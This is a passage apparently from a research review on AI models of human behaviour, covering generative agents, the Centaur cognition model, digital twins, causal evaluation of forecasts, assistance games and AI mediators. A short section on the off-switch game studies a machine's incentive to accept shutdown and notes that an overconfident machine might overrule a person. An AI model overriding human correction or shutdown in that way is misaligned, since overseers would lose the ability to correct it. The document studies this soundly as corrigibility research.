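| Planning | Social trips as a share of all trips | 15.4% | 12.3% | 23.3% |
| Planning | Median length of a social trip | 5.02 km | 3.44 km | 8.06 km |
| Learning | Relative travel in week 3 | 0.225 | 0.297 | 0.630 |
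| Learning | Relative travel in week 6 | 0.139 | 0.110 | 0.190 |

Agents with and without planning had the same need for company. Those without planning visited friends in person too often and travelled too far, because they didn't consider whether a message would do or whether another friend lived closer. The full agents, by contrast, stayed too close to home. In the pandemic, the full agents also reproduced part of the difference in behaviour between people with high and low incomes, while agents without learning behaved almost identically whatever their income.

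### Are the needs the true causes?

These results show that agents with simulated needs can move around a city much as a population does, but not that people move for the same reasons. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, illustrate the difference with an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can give the same answers as a person multiplying numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that this problem is worse with language models, because a badly wrong model of thinking can still produce realistic totals and the reasoning behind them is hard to inspect.

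Yan and colleagues' comparison includes two models that do not simulate hunger or loneliness. Act2Loc, which combines machine learning with a mechanistic model of movement, had an error of 0.024 on the radius of travel, and DiffTraj, which generates artificial GPS tracks, had 0.027. Both nearly match the 0.023 of the agents with simulated needs. Those agents did clearly better on some other measures, such as the order of a person's intentions during the day, but the movement records did not measure how hungry or lonely anyone was.

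How closely a simulation matches a real event can depend heavily on its designers' choices. Bourgais and colleagues modelled the 2013 fire at the Kiss nightclub in Brazil, which killed 242 people. With between 1,200 and 1,400 agents, the average simulated death toll was 230 to 249. But the researchers had tuned the amounts of smoke at which agents fled or lost their way, and had little testimony about what people did inside. When they set every personality trait to its lowest value, an average of 3.4 agents died, compared with 362.8 at the highest value. They attribute the early escapes to fear spreading between agents. In their formulas, however, fear spreads only from extroverted agents to ones with little emotional control. No agent is extroverted at the lowest setting and none lacks emotional control at the highest, so fear cannot spread at either. The difference more likely comes from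 how strongly each agent felt fear on its own, which means the researchers probably named the wrong cause even though they had the whole program available.

Population patterns also reveal little about individuals. Suppose Ana travels 2 km a day and Ben travels 10 km, but a simulation swaps their distances. Its distribution of distances would be exactly right, even though its prediction for each person would be wrong. Mediators need forecasts about the particular people they are working with, so this simulation would be useless to them.

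Defenders can reply that ablation rules out some of these worries, because removing the simulated needs makes the agents' travel much less realistic. This is good evidence that the program depends on its motivation component, but people may not depend on anything similar. Removing a component that the rest of the program relies on can also break the program. A fairer test would replace needs with a rival explanation, such as habit or a work timetable, and compare the two.

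Dong and colleagues' results show why one successful ablation can mislead. They simulated learned helplessness, in which people who couldn't stop an unpleasant noise give up trying even when they can. People in the group that became helpless failed to stop the noise 50 per cent of the time. The basic agents failed 5 per cent of the time and the full ones 53 per cent, which suggests that the added parts matter. But agents with only the layered emotions failed 55 per cent of the time, and agents with only a self-reflection module failed 61 per cent. Either part was enough to produce helplessness, so the match with human behaviour doesn't show which of them, if either, resembles the human cause.

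A second reply is that the same design worked in three settings, and a false account of human motives should fail somewhere. This argument is stronger in principle, because fewer wrong models can reproduce several patterns at once. Researchers who build simulations have long required this of their models, a method called pattern-oriented modelling. But Yan and colleagues' evidence for transfer is thin. They removed each part of the design in only one setting, so nobody knows whether needs improve the pandemic results or learning improves the Beijing results. All three settings also concern where people travel, so success in them is little evidence that the agents would argue, forgive or keep a promise as people do.

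The pandemic had also already happened, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that many simulated "predictions" only reproduce known patterns and fail in new situations. Zhao and colleagues accept that a forecast can be useful without modelling the right causes, just as a barometer helps to predict the weather, as long as people can check it against what happens. An untried intervention has no past outcomes to check, so trust in the forecast has to depend on how well the simulation captures the mechanism. Mediators' proposals are usually untried in this way. If a simulated Ben accepts a guest curfew, that is therefore weak evidence that the real Ben will, though the simulation may still help designers find faults in a mediator before real people use it.

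A more direct test would be to ask people several times a day how hungry, tired or lonely they are. Researchers could then start one simulated agent with a person's own answers and another with someone else's, and see whether the first agent better predicts what that person does next. If both did equally well, the recorded needs would not be improving the forecast. Researchers could make a similar comparison using agents built from interviews with real people.

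## Predicting what real people will do

Researchers can check a forecast about a real person against what that person later does. Usually they hide part of a record from a program and test how well it predicts the missing part. A program can do well on such a test by knowing how people behave on average, without being able to distinguish one person from another. A program that predicts individuals accurately can still be a poor guide to what a mediator should propose.

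### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to predict the choices people make in psychology experiments. The researchers gathered the results of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text. In one game, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and the text lists every choice and what it paid. The collection, Psych-101, also covers memory, planning and learning from examples, but it contains little social psychology.

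The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They left the model's 70 billion adjustable numbers unchanged and added new ones, 0.15 per cent as many. They trained only the new numbers, so that the model would assign higher probability to the choices participants had actually made. Training took about five days on a single chip.

For each experiment, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Lower is better, and a model that gives two options equal probability scores 0.69. They compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with 14 specialised models from cognitive science, then repeated the comparison on tasks outside the training data.

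| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine game with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A model would score 0.44 if it gave every choice people actually made a probability of 64 per cent. The equivalent for the specialised models is 57 per cent, so Centaur's lead is not huge. It is consistent, though, as Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments that had a specialised model.

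The comparison was a little unfair to the specialised models. Each had to use the same settings for every participant, whereas Centaur was given all of a participant's earlier choices and could detect habits in them, such as a tendency to switch after a loss. In the game with three slot machines, the specialised model also had to use settings fitted to the game with two. That model scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 that guessing would give.

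Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some games by itself, feeding its own choices back into it. In a slot-machine game it earned 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8. They took another test from a study in which people tried to predict the moves of human players and of an artificial player with similar statistics. Like the original participants, Centaur predicted the human players much better, and was right 64 per cent of the time about them and 35 per cent about the artificial player.

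### Does Centaur use the task or a shortcut?

People's choices follow patterns that have little to do with the task. Someone who has pressed the left button five times in a row may well press it again. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. In some experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models even after Xie and Zhu removed the task from the text and left only the choices.

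*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) reports similar tests on the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best. When only the choices were left in the prompt, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four. Liu and Ding then replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. A model that obeyed would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks. They conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions.

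Their own results also show that Centaur makes some use of the text, since it did significantly better with the original version in every comparison. The misleading version kept the description of each trial. In a game about planting trees, that description included how many points the participant would have earned by accepting a tree, which reveals most of what the missing instructions said.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation more widely. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, then removed information from the text of 27 experiments and measured how much of the predictive skill survived in eight of the models:

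R = (ln k − score with text removed) / (ln k − score with full text).

k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing, so R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. Removing the instructions left R at 0.84. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of each trial with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", R fell to −0.12. With only the choices and a list of possible responses, R was −0.26. Past choices were enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had studied, but not in most others.

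This is good evidence that such models do more than continue a pattern of button presses, but it probably exaggerates how much they depend on the details. A model that only lacked information could guess and score 0, so scores below 0 suggest that the unfamiliar wording also misled it. The eight models were also smaller relatives of Centaur rather than Centaur itself.

Centaur's creators have said little publicly about the shortcut criticism. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they did not answer the site's questions about Liu and Ding's study before the article came out. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the site that four tasks were too few to refute the wider programme but enough to "shift the burden of proof".

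Centaur's developers have also responded to the objection that prediction does not explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would fit almost any data with some regularity in it, even if no mind produced them. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet offer a new theory of the mind, at least "not out of the box", and that he sees it as a benchmark for such theories. For example, if a specialised model predicts much worse than Centaur, it must be missing some pattern in people's choices.

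### Unfamiliar tasks

In the same interview, Binz defended Centaur's ability to generalise. He pointed to a game in which people steer a spaceship in search of treasure. When the researchers replaced the spaceship with a flying carpet, Centaur carried over the same strategy, as people had.

Critics have found tasks where Centaur fails. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people work out a rule for sorting cards and must notice when it changes. Centaur had not trained on this test, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that it predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model did. When Centaur took the test, it kept to old rules for longer than people do. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a news story from the journal Science, describes further tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. Centaur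 recalled up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and would give reaction times of one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers's team argue that the model's earlier tests were not severe enough to expose such behaviour.

Oh and Gobet measured the problem on 18 new experiments. On familiar experiments, their eight main models had scored between 0.51 and 0.54, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. On the new experiments, the scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and larger models did clearly better. Only three of the 14 models beat the best language model that had not been trained on Psych-101. More participants in the same experiments would add little, but Oh and Gobet think a wider range of experiments might help. Arguing about guests is very different from playing a slot machine, so Centaur's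 scores are little evidence of how well it would predict such an argument.

Binz and many co-authors have since built Psych-201, a collection 3.5 times as large. Using it, they found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, across every model family and size they tested (*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, 2026). The chatbot that talks to Ana may therefore predict her choices less accurately than the raw model it came from.

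### From people in general to one person

Centaur predicts a particular person's next choice, but only from that person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Psych-101 never follows anyone from one experiment to another, as Oh and Gobet point out, so researchers can't use it to find out whether the way someone gambles helps to predict the way they bargain. It also contains little about participants' age, personality or circumstances, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge.

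Joon Sung Park and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Smallville, tried to model whole people in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and had it answer questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

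On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the agents gave the same answers as the people they modelled 69 per cent of the time. The participants repeated their own answers 81 per cent of the time when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 85 per cent, the number that news reports usually quote. Agents that knew only a few demographic facts about a person reached 71 per cent on the same scale, so much of the accuracy came from knowing a person's demographic group. The interview-based agents did less well in games about sharing and investing money, which are closer to negotiation. The correlation between their decisions and people's was 0.66 after a similar adjustment for people's inconsistency.

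In a stricter test in 2025, Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on a panel of Americans and their "digital twins". Each twin was a language model answering as one person, based on a detailed record of that person's earlier answers. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* compared the two on 164 outcomes. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's. Detailed personal data helped somewhat in ranking people against each other but did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answer or the group's average.

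Predictions can be highly accurate and still correlate weakly with what people do. Suppose that 80 of 100 roommates would accept quiet hours from eleven. A program that predicts "accept" for everyone is right 80 per cent of the time, but it misses all 20 who would refuse, and they are the most likely to need a mediator. A fair test of a personal model should therefore compare it with a forecast that ignores who the person is, as Park and colleagues partly did with their demographic agents.

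Language models can also mispredict how a group of people will behave. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) used a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The best request depends on how many steps ahead the other player is thinking. Nearly all the advanced methods tested failed to reproduce the spread of people's requests. This failure matters for bargaining because people also choose offers by guessing what the other side will do.

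### Moves people choose and moves a machine chooses

A mediator uses forecasts to decide what to do, and records of past conversations can mislead it even when they yield accurate predictions. Suppose Ana's assistant has records of 200 evenings when she and Ben argued by text about guests. Each time, Ana either offered him an extra guest night or explained her reasons again. She tended to make the offer when Ben had been friendly at breakfast, because she expected him to agree, but the messages don't mention breakfast.

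| Ben's mood | Ana's move | Evenings | Ben agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Concession | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Friendly | Explanation | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Hostile | Concession | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Hostile | Explanation | 80 | 24 (30%) |

Explaining worked better than conceding whatever Ben's mood, but an assistant that learned from the messages would advise Ana to concede, because Ben agreed after 68 of the 100 concessions and only 42 of the 100 explanations. If Ana had explained on all 200 evenings, without conceding anything, Ben would have agreed on about 120 of them, compared with about 100 if she had always conceded.

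Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, express the difference in the notation of causal inference, where h is the conversation so far, a is the next move and Y is the other person's response. Records show P(Y | h, a), the probability of a response given that somebody chose to make the move. To choose a move, an assistant needs P(Y | h, do(a)), the probability of the response if the assistant sets the move itself. For Ana's concessions, the first probability is 68 per cent and the second is 50 per cent.

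The 68 per cent figure is a good forecast as long as Ana keeps choosing in her usual way. It becomes wrong once the assistant acts on it, because she will then also concede on evenings when Ben is hostile. More records of the same kind would make the figure more precise but would not correct this error.

Records are sometimes enough to show which move works better. If the assistant knew Ben's mood, it could compare the two moves within each mood and find that explaining works better. The records have to include whatever affects both the choice of move and the response, and they have to contain examples of each move in similar situations. Each move also has to be well defined. People in a dispute notice tones of voice and remember old favours, so an assistant can rarely be sure that its records are complete. The alternative is to choose some moves at random, which breaks the link between Ben's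 mood and what Ana does.

### How often researchers have tested this

Jiang and Wang studied how often researchers check a forecast of this second kind. They collected 113 works from 1999 to 2026, most of them about agents that model others, and classified the main evaluation in the 106 works where this was possible.

| What the main evaluation tested | Works |
|---|---|
| Inferring what another agent thinks or feels now | 25 |
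| Whether the system achieved its objective | 40 |
| Predicting what follows actions in recorded data | 32 |
| A person's response to an action that the system or experimenter chose | 9 |

The 40 works on task success include a negotiation program from 2017 that simulated its partner's replies before deciding what to say. Its designers reported how good its deals were, but not whether the simulated replies matched the partner's actual ones. A program like this might do well because it makes sensible offers, even if its model of the partner is poor.

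The last nine works come from robotics and tutoring. Jiang and Wang checked whether each one forecast responses from information available beforehand, used the agent's chosen action in the forecast, and scored the forecast on responses not used to fit the model. Only two met all three criteria. Five others had partial evidence, such as a model scored on the same data used to fit it, and two measured responses without scoring a forecast. One of those two, published in 2016, tested an autonomous car that planned its movements based on how they would affect a human driver. The researchers plotted the predicted and actual behaviour together but did not calculate the error.

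Neither of the two successful studies used a language model. Jiang and Wang read every experiment in the 25 works that used one, including side experiments, and found none that met the conditions. DialToM came close, but the people in its recorded conversations were replying to each other, not to moves a system had chosen.

The audit has weaknesses, most of which Jiang and Wang describe themselves. Language models generated the first classifications, and one author, who knew the hypothesis, reviewed them all. The other author regraded the decisive cases without seeing the first author's answers, agreed on seven of the nine grades and picked out the same two studies. Jiang and Wang also widened the inclusion rule after assembling the sample, although removing the affected works still leaves both studies. More seriously, the earlier searches missed both studies, which turned up only in a late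 search aimed at finding such cases, so there may well be others. The audit supports the claim that tests of this kind are rare among the works it covers, but it can't show how rare they are in the field as a whole.

### Two studies that scored such a forecast

In the first study, Mandel and colleagues (2014) used a model to predict what learners would do next in an educational game. A program chose each teaching activity at random from the valid options, and the researchers tested the model on learners whose records they had not used to fit it. Because the choice was random, the effect of an activity could not be confused with the reasons a teacher might have had for choosing it.

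They also used the models to choose a teaching policy, and found that a model could improve its predictions yet select a policy that earned less reward. This can happen because a prediction score counts every error equally, while a decision depends only on which option has the highest forecast. In Ana's case, the true chances that Ben agrees are 50 per cent after a concession and 60 per cent after an explanation. One model might forecast 40 and 80 per cent, and another 56 and 54. The second is closer on average but recommends the concession, while the first has larger errors but correctly recommends the explanation. An agent that chooses between moves therefore needs to be tested on the difference between its forecasts as well as on each forecast alone.

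Soh and colleagues (2020) studied trust in robots. Each participant watched a robot succeed or fail at randomly assigned tasks, with the outcomes programmed in advance, and then rated how much they would trust it with other tasks. The model had to predict these ratings for people or tasks it had not been trained on. This is closer to what a mediator does, since a broken promise about guests may change how much Ana trusts Ben with the rent. But rating trust is easier than acting on it, and the participants had no dispute with the robot.

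### A one-step negotiation test

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment that would apply the same method to negotiation. Nobody has yet run it. It would work as follows:

1. The researchers set up several negotiations and fix in advance which turn they will study. They write two complete messages for it. One concedes an item, and the other repeats the existing offer with a justification. Participants learn about both when they consent.
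2. They train three predictors on other people and then stop changing them. One uses only the conversation so far, one only the move, and one both. Each predictor's forecasts go on record before anyone selects a move.
3. They choose one of the two messages at random, send it word for word, and note whether the person accepts in the next reply.
4. They score each forecast by its squared error, known as the Brier score. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the person accepts and 0.49 if they don't, so lower is better.

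The predictor that uses both the conversation and the move has to beat the one that uses only the conversation by a reliable margin, to show that knowing the move helps. It also has to reliably beat the one that uses only the move, to show that the model has learned something from the conversation, and not just that people accept concessions more often than justifications.

The random choice matters because it can reveal poor forecasts that a test on records would miss, as it would with Ana's assistant. On the 200 recorded evenings, the assistant's forecasts of 68 and 42 per cent have an average Brier score of 0.231, better than the 0.248 for a program that ignores the move and always says 55 per cent. If a coin decided Ana's move and Ben were friendly half the time, the assistant's score would worsen to 0.277, while the simpler program's would stay at 0.248.

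The experiment covers only the next reply. Ben might accept an extra guest night this evening, learn that Ana gives way, and hold out for another next month. The experiment also compares different people who received different messages, so it can't show how any one person would have answered a message they didn't get. Trials of mediators can measure how a whole dispute ends, but Jiang and Wang note that a system may succeed without an accurate model of the people it deals with. To find out whether the model helped, a researcher would have to score both its forecasts and the outcome in the same trial.

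## Experiments with assistants that infer a person's goal

Helping one person with a task is simpler than mediating, because the helper and the person want the same result. Most formal work on this kind of help uses the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In this game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function. The reward depends on a goal that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities after each of the person's actions.

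A robot can share a person's reward function without copying the person's desires. If it sees Ana make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her rather than for itself.

### Why an uncertain machine waits

Suppose a household robot finds papers spread over the kitchen table. If Ana wants the table cleared, clearing it would be worth 4 to her. If she is halfway through sorting receipts, clearing it would be worth −6. The robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that she wants it cleared.

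| Robot's choice | Ana wants it cleared (70%) | Ana is sorting (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the table at once | 4 | −6 | 1.0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer to clear it and wait for her answer | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |

Asking first scores 1.8 higher than clearing the table at once, so it is worthwhile unless the inconvenience to Ana of being interrupted exceeds 1.8. If she says no, the robot learns that she is sorting. Clearing the table would now score −6, so the robot has no reason to resist the correction.

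In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that if a machine is unsure whether its plan is good for a person, and the person will judge the plan correctly, the machine does better by letting the person switch it off.

The robot has less incentive to ask Ana if it is confident or she makes mistakes. When it is 70 per cent sure, asking is best as long as she gives the wrong answer less than 39 per cent of the time. When it is 95 per cent sure, that limit falls to about 7 per cent. Not asking is sometimes sensible, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a wrongly confident machine would overrule an adult for the same reason.

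### When actions become messages

People can also make their goals easier to infer. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples. But a robot that saw this would overestimate the preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

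The same paper compared two kinds of demonstration in a simulated grid world, using 500 reward functions. A demonstrator who acted only to collect reward went to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while one who was trying to teach also visited other good places, and the robot learned the rewards better from the teacher. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that teaching was also part of the best strategy in those games.

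Teaching works only if the robot interprets the action as a message. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, July 2026) shows what can happen if it doesn't. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, starting with the person. The person wants either an L shape, which needs one block on top and one at the side, or a second shape, which needs two at the side. Suppose the robot assigns the L a probability of 80 per cent.

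A literal robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. On that assumption, someone who wants the second shape always starts at the side, but so do half of those who want an L. Starting at the side therefore raises the probability of the second shape only from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33. The robot still considers an L more likely and puts its block on top. If the second shape's starting probability is below a third, someone who wants it cannot get it.

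One round of reasoning about each other solves this:

1. The robot imagines a person who is working with a literal robot that occasionally makes mistakes.
2. If this person wants an L, they do better by starting on top, because the literal robot then knows that the other block goes at the side. With the robot's β set to 1, it would make the wrong move 12 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent if the person started at the side.
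3. People who want an L should therefore start on top, so a block at the side must mean the second shape. The robot adds another block at the side and completes it.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one such round gives the best possible result in any game where each goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person. They tested the method only in simulation. A real person who wants an L might start at the side without thinking about the robot, which would then build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac argue that such a robot is easier to steer even if its model of the person is inaccurate. This is true for people who know or learn the signals, but others may be better off with the literal robot.

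### Coordinating with real people

A machine can learn behaviour that works well with copies of itself but badly with people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks fill a pot with onions, wait, and serve the soup. They trained some agents only with copies of themselves or with a group of similar agents, and another agent with a program that imitated recorded human players.

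Sixty people each played with one agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with simulated partners that imitated humans scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-trained agents acted as if everyone would move in one direction during each part of the task, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. An unexpected move in a shared kitchen can lower the score for both players, whereas an opponent's mistake in a competitive game such as Go helps the machine.

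The difference was smaller than in simulations, probably because real people learned to work around the agents' habits. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether imitated humans helped only by exposing the agent to more varied situations, in which case training in many kitchens might work as well.

An agent can learn to coordinate with people without training on recordings of them. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in many computer-generated kitchens, where its partners were programs with different habits and skill levels. The agent then played with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than five other agents, four of which had trained in those kitchens, and participants rated it the most adaptable.

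Modelling the partner still seems to help. The agent also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like next, which depends partly on the partner's next move. Without this training, it scored lower when paired with unfamiliar programs. It predicted people's movements better than chance, but Zhang and colleagues say it picked up on a partner's general skill rather than specific intentions.

Partners can also differ in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose training partners all made onion soup, because that was the most efficient way to score. When a person preferred to cook with tomatoes, the agent spoiled the person's plan.

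### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that had to work out a person's goal during the task. The person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, following a transparent blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

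Standard reinforcement learning mostly taught the assistant to do nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and cost points. AssistanceZero instead separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. To look ahead in the building task, the assistant needs to predict both the goal and the person's behaviour:

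1. A neural network reads the history of the game. It estimates which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, which moves look promising for the assistant, and how many points are still to come.
2. The program imagines making one of the promising moves and draws a likely human move from its predictions.
3. It scores the result by averaging over the possible houses. If a position has a 70 per cent chance of needing brick, placing brick there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40 per cent it would lose 0.2, so waiting is better.
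4. It repeats this many times, exploring further ahead along the better sequences, and favours the moves it has explored most.

During training, the assistant worked with a simulated builder. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several kinds of builder, including some that only tried to score as many points as possible. Those built faster than people, predicted human actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. They chose a builder that combined a search for good moves with imitation of five people in 18 recorded sessions. They compared AssistanceZero with a supervised model trained first to predict builders' actions and then to imitate an expert human helper. The table shows the results with the simulated builder.

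| Assistant | Builder's actions | House completed | Part built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Supervised model | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each practised building a house and built it four more times, once alone and once each with the supervised model, AssistanceZero and an expert human player. The order varied between participants so that practice wouldn't favour one condition. They didn't know which helper they had.

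On a five-point scale, participants rated the supervised model's helpfulness at 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero showed several behaviours that nobody had programmed. For example, when it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Participants were impressed by how it learned from such corrections.

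This is good evidence that inferring a goal can save people work, though the sample was small. The comparison with the supervised model is less convincing, because that model learned how to help from only nine recorded sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human ratings, as many chatbots are. They suggest using assistance games to train language models, treating messages as actions, but they haven't tested this.

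### Goals the machine has not considered

An assistance game requires its designer to list the possible goals and give each a starting probability. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that this only replaces the problem of specifying the right reward with that of specifying the right probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, a goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever the person does. If the designer left sorting receipts off the list, the robot at the kitchen table will have no reason to ask Ana whether that is what she is doing. The assistant also needs an accurate model of how goals lead to actions, since behaviour alone can't reveal the goal.

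Some assistants use a language model to keep adding to the list of goals a person might have. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a system that uses conversation to propose, rank and discard goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for a robot arm that a person steers. After the arm opens an oven, for example, the language model might suggest putting food in it. The robot helps with the suggestion that best fits the person's steering, or returns full control to the person if none fits. In a study, 12 participants spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with existing methods.

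Returning control to the person is the more important safeguard, because a language model can also miss the true goal. This safeguard fails if the person's movements happen to fit one of the wrong goals the model suggested.

### People who do not know their goal

The theory also assumes that people know what they want, but Chloe may not have decided what house rules she would like, since she has not named any. An assistant can ask questions to help with vague goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for a quick Italian dinner and starts boiling water. The robot fetches pasta, then asks whether the person wants red or white sauce.

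The robot asks when

−Σ p(g) × ln p(g) > C × ln n,

where p(g) is the probability of goal g, n is the number of plausible goals, and C is the cost of interrupting. The left side is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two equally likely sauces, the robot asks if C is below 1. If it is already 90 per cent sure of red, it asks only if C is below 0.47. C rises after each question and then falls, so the robot doesn't keep interrupting. In cooking tasks, mostly simulated, it made fewer mistakes than systems that used only actions or only language.

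This method treats the answer as evidence of a goal the person already had. But the question may have made the person think about sauce for the first time, or a suggestion may have changed their mind. No result described here shows how to tell these cases apart.

### Changing goals and several people

Most of these experiments involve one person whose goal stays the same throughout the task. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) allow the person's preferences to change every round. They give practical methods by which the person and the machine learn to work together. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The researchers also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a standard assumption about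 hard computing problems is false.

However, the guarantee holds only if the person's sequence of preferences doesn't depend on their interaction with the machine. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning to help has fundamental limits when preferences respond to the interaction. Preferences often change this way in a shared flat, where Ana may want stricter quiet hours because the assistant's last suggestion annoyed her.

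When an assistant serves several people, they may not share a reward for it to pursue. If Ana wants quiet and Ben wants guests, somebody has to decide how to weigh their goals, which is a bargaining problem. Their actions also become less reliable evidence of what they want. A person working alone with an assistant gains by showing exactly how much they want something, but Ana may gain more from a mediator by exaggerating how badly she sleeps.

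## Experiments with AI mediators in disputes

A mediator works for people whose goals conflict, so it has to judge when to interrupt them and what to suggest. Researchers first tested language models on these two tasks by having them comment on written disputes, without showing the comments to the disputants.

### Comments on written disputes

For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes, each four messages long, about matters such as parcels, noise and land. For every dispute, a person and GPT-4o separately chose up to three kinds of intervention, such as encouraging the two sides to exchange information or suggesting a break, from a list of 13 published by Canada's Department of Justice. Each then wrote a message to the disputants based on the person's choice. Evaluators compared the results without knowing which came from the model.

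Tan and colleagues report that the model's choice of intervention was as good as the person's or better in 62 per cent of disputes, but this includes ties. Evaluators preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the person's in 19, which is nearly even. The model did better at writing messages. Evaluators preferred its message in 60 per cent of disputes and rated it at least equal in 84 per cent.

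The researchers wrote the human messages themselves. None of the writers or evaluators had experience of mediation or spoke English as a first language, so evaluators may have preferred some of the model's messages because they were fluent. Evaluators also rated human writers lower for assigning blame or proposing very specific solutions. In one dispute, someone refuses to delete a picture of another person from social media. The human writer told them that the law required them to delete it, while GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both would find funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which sounds more neutral, but the person in the picture may need to know their rights.

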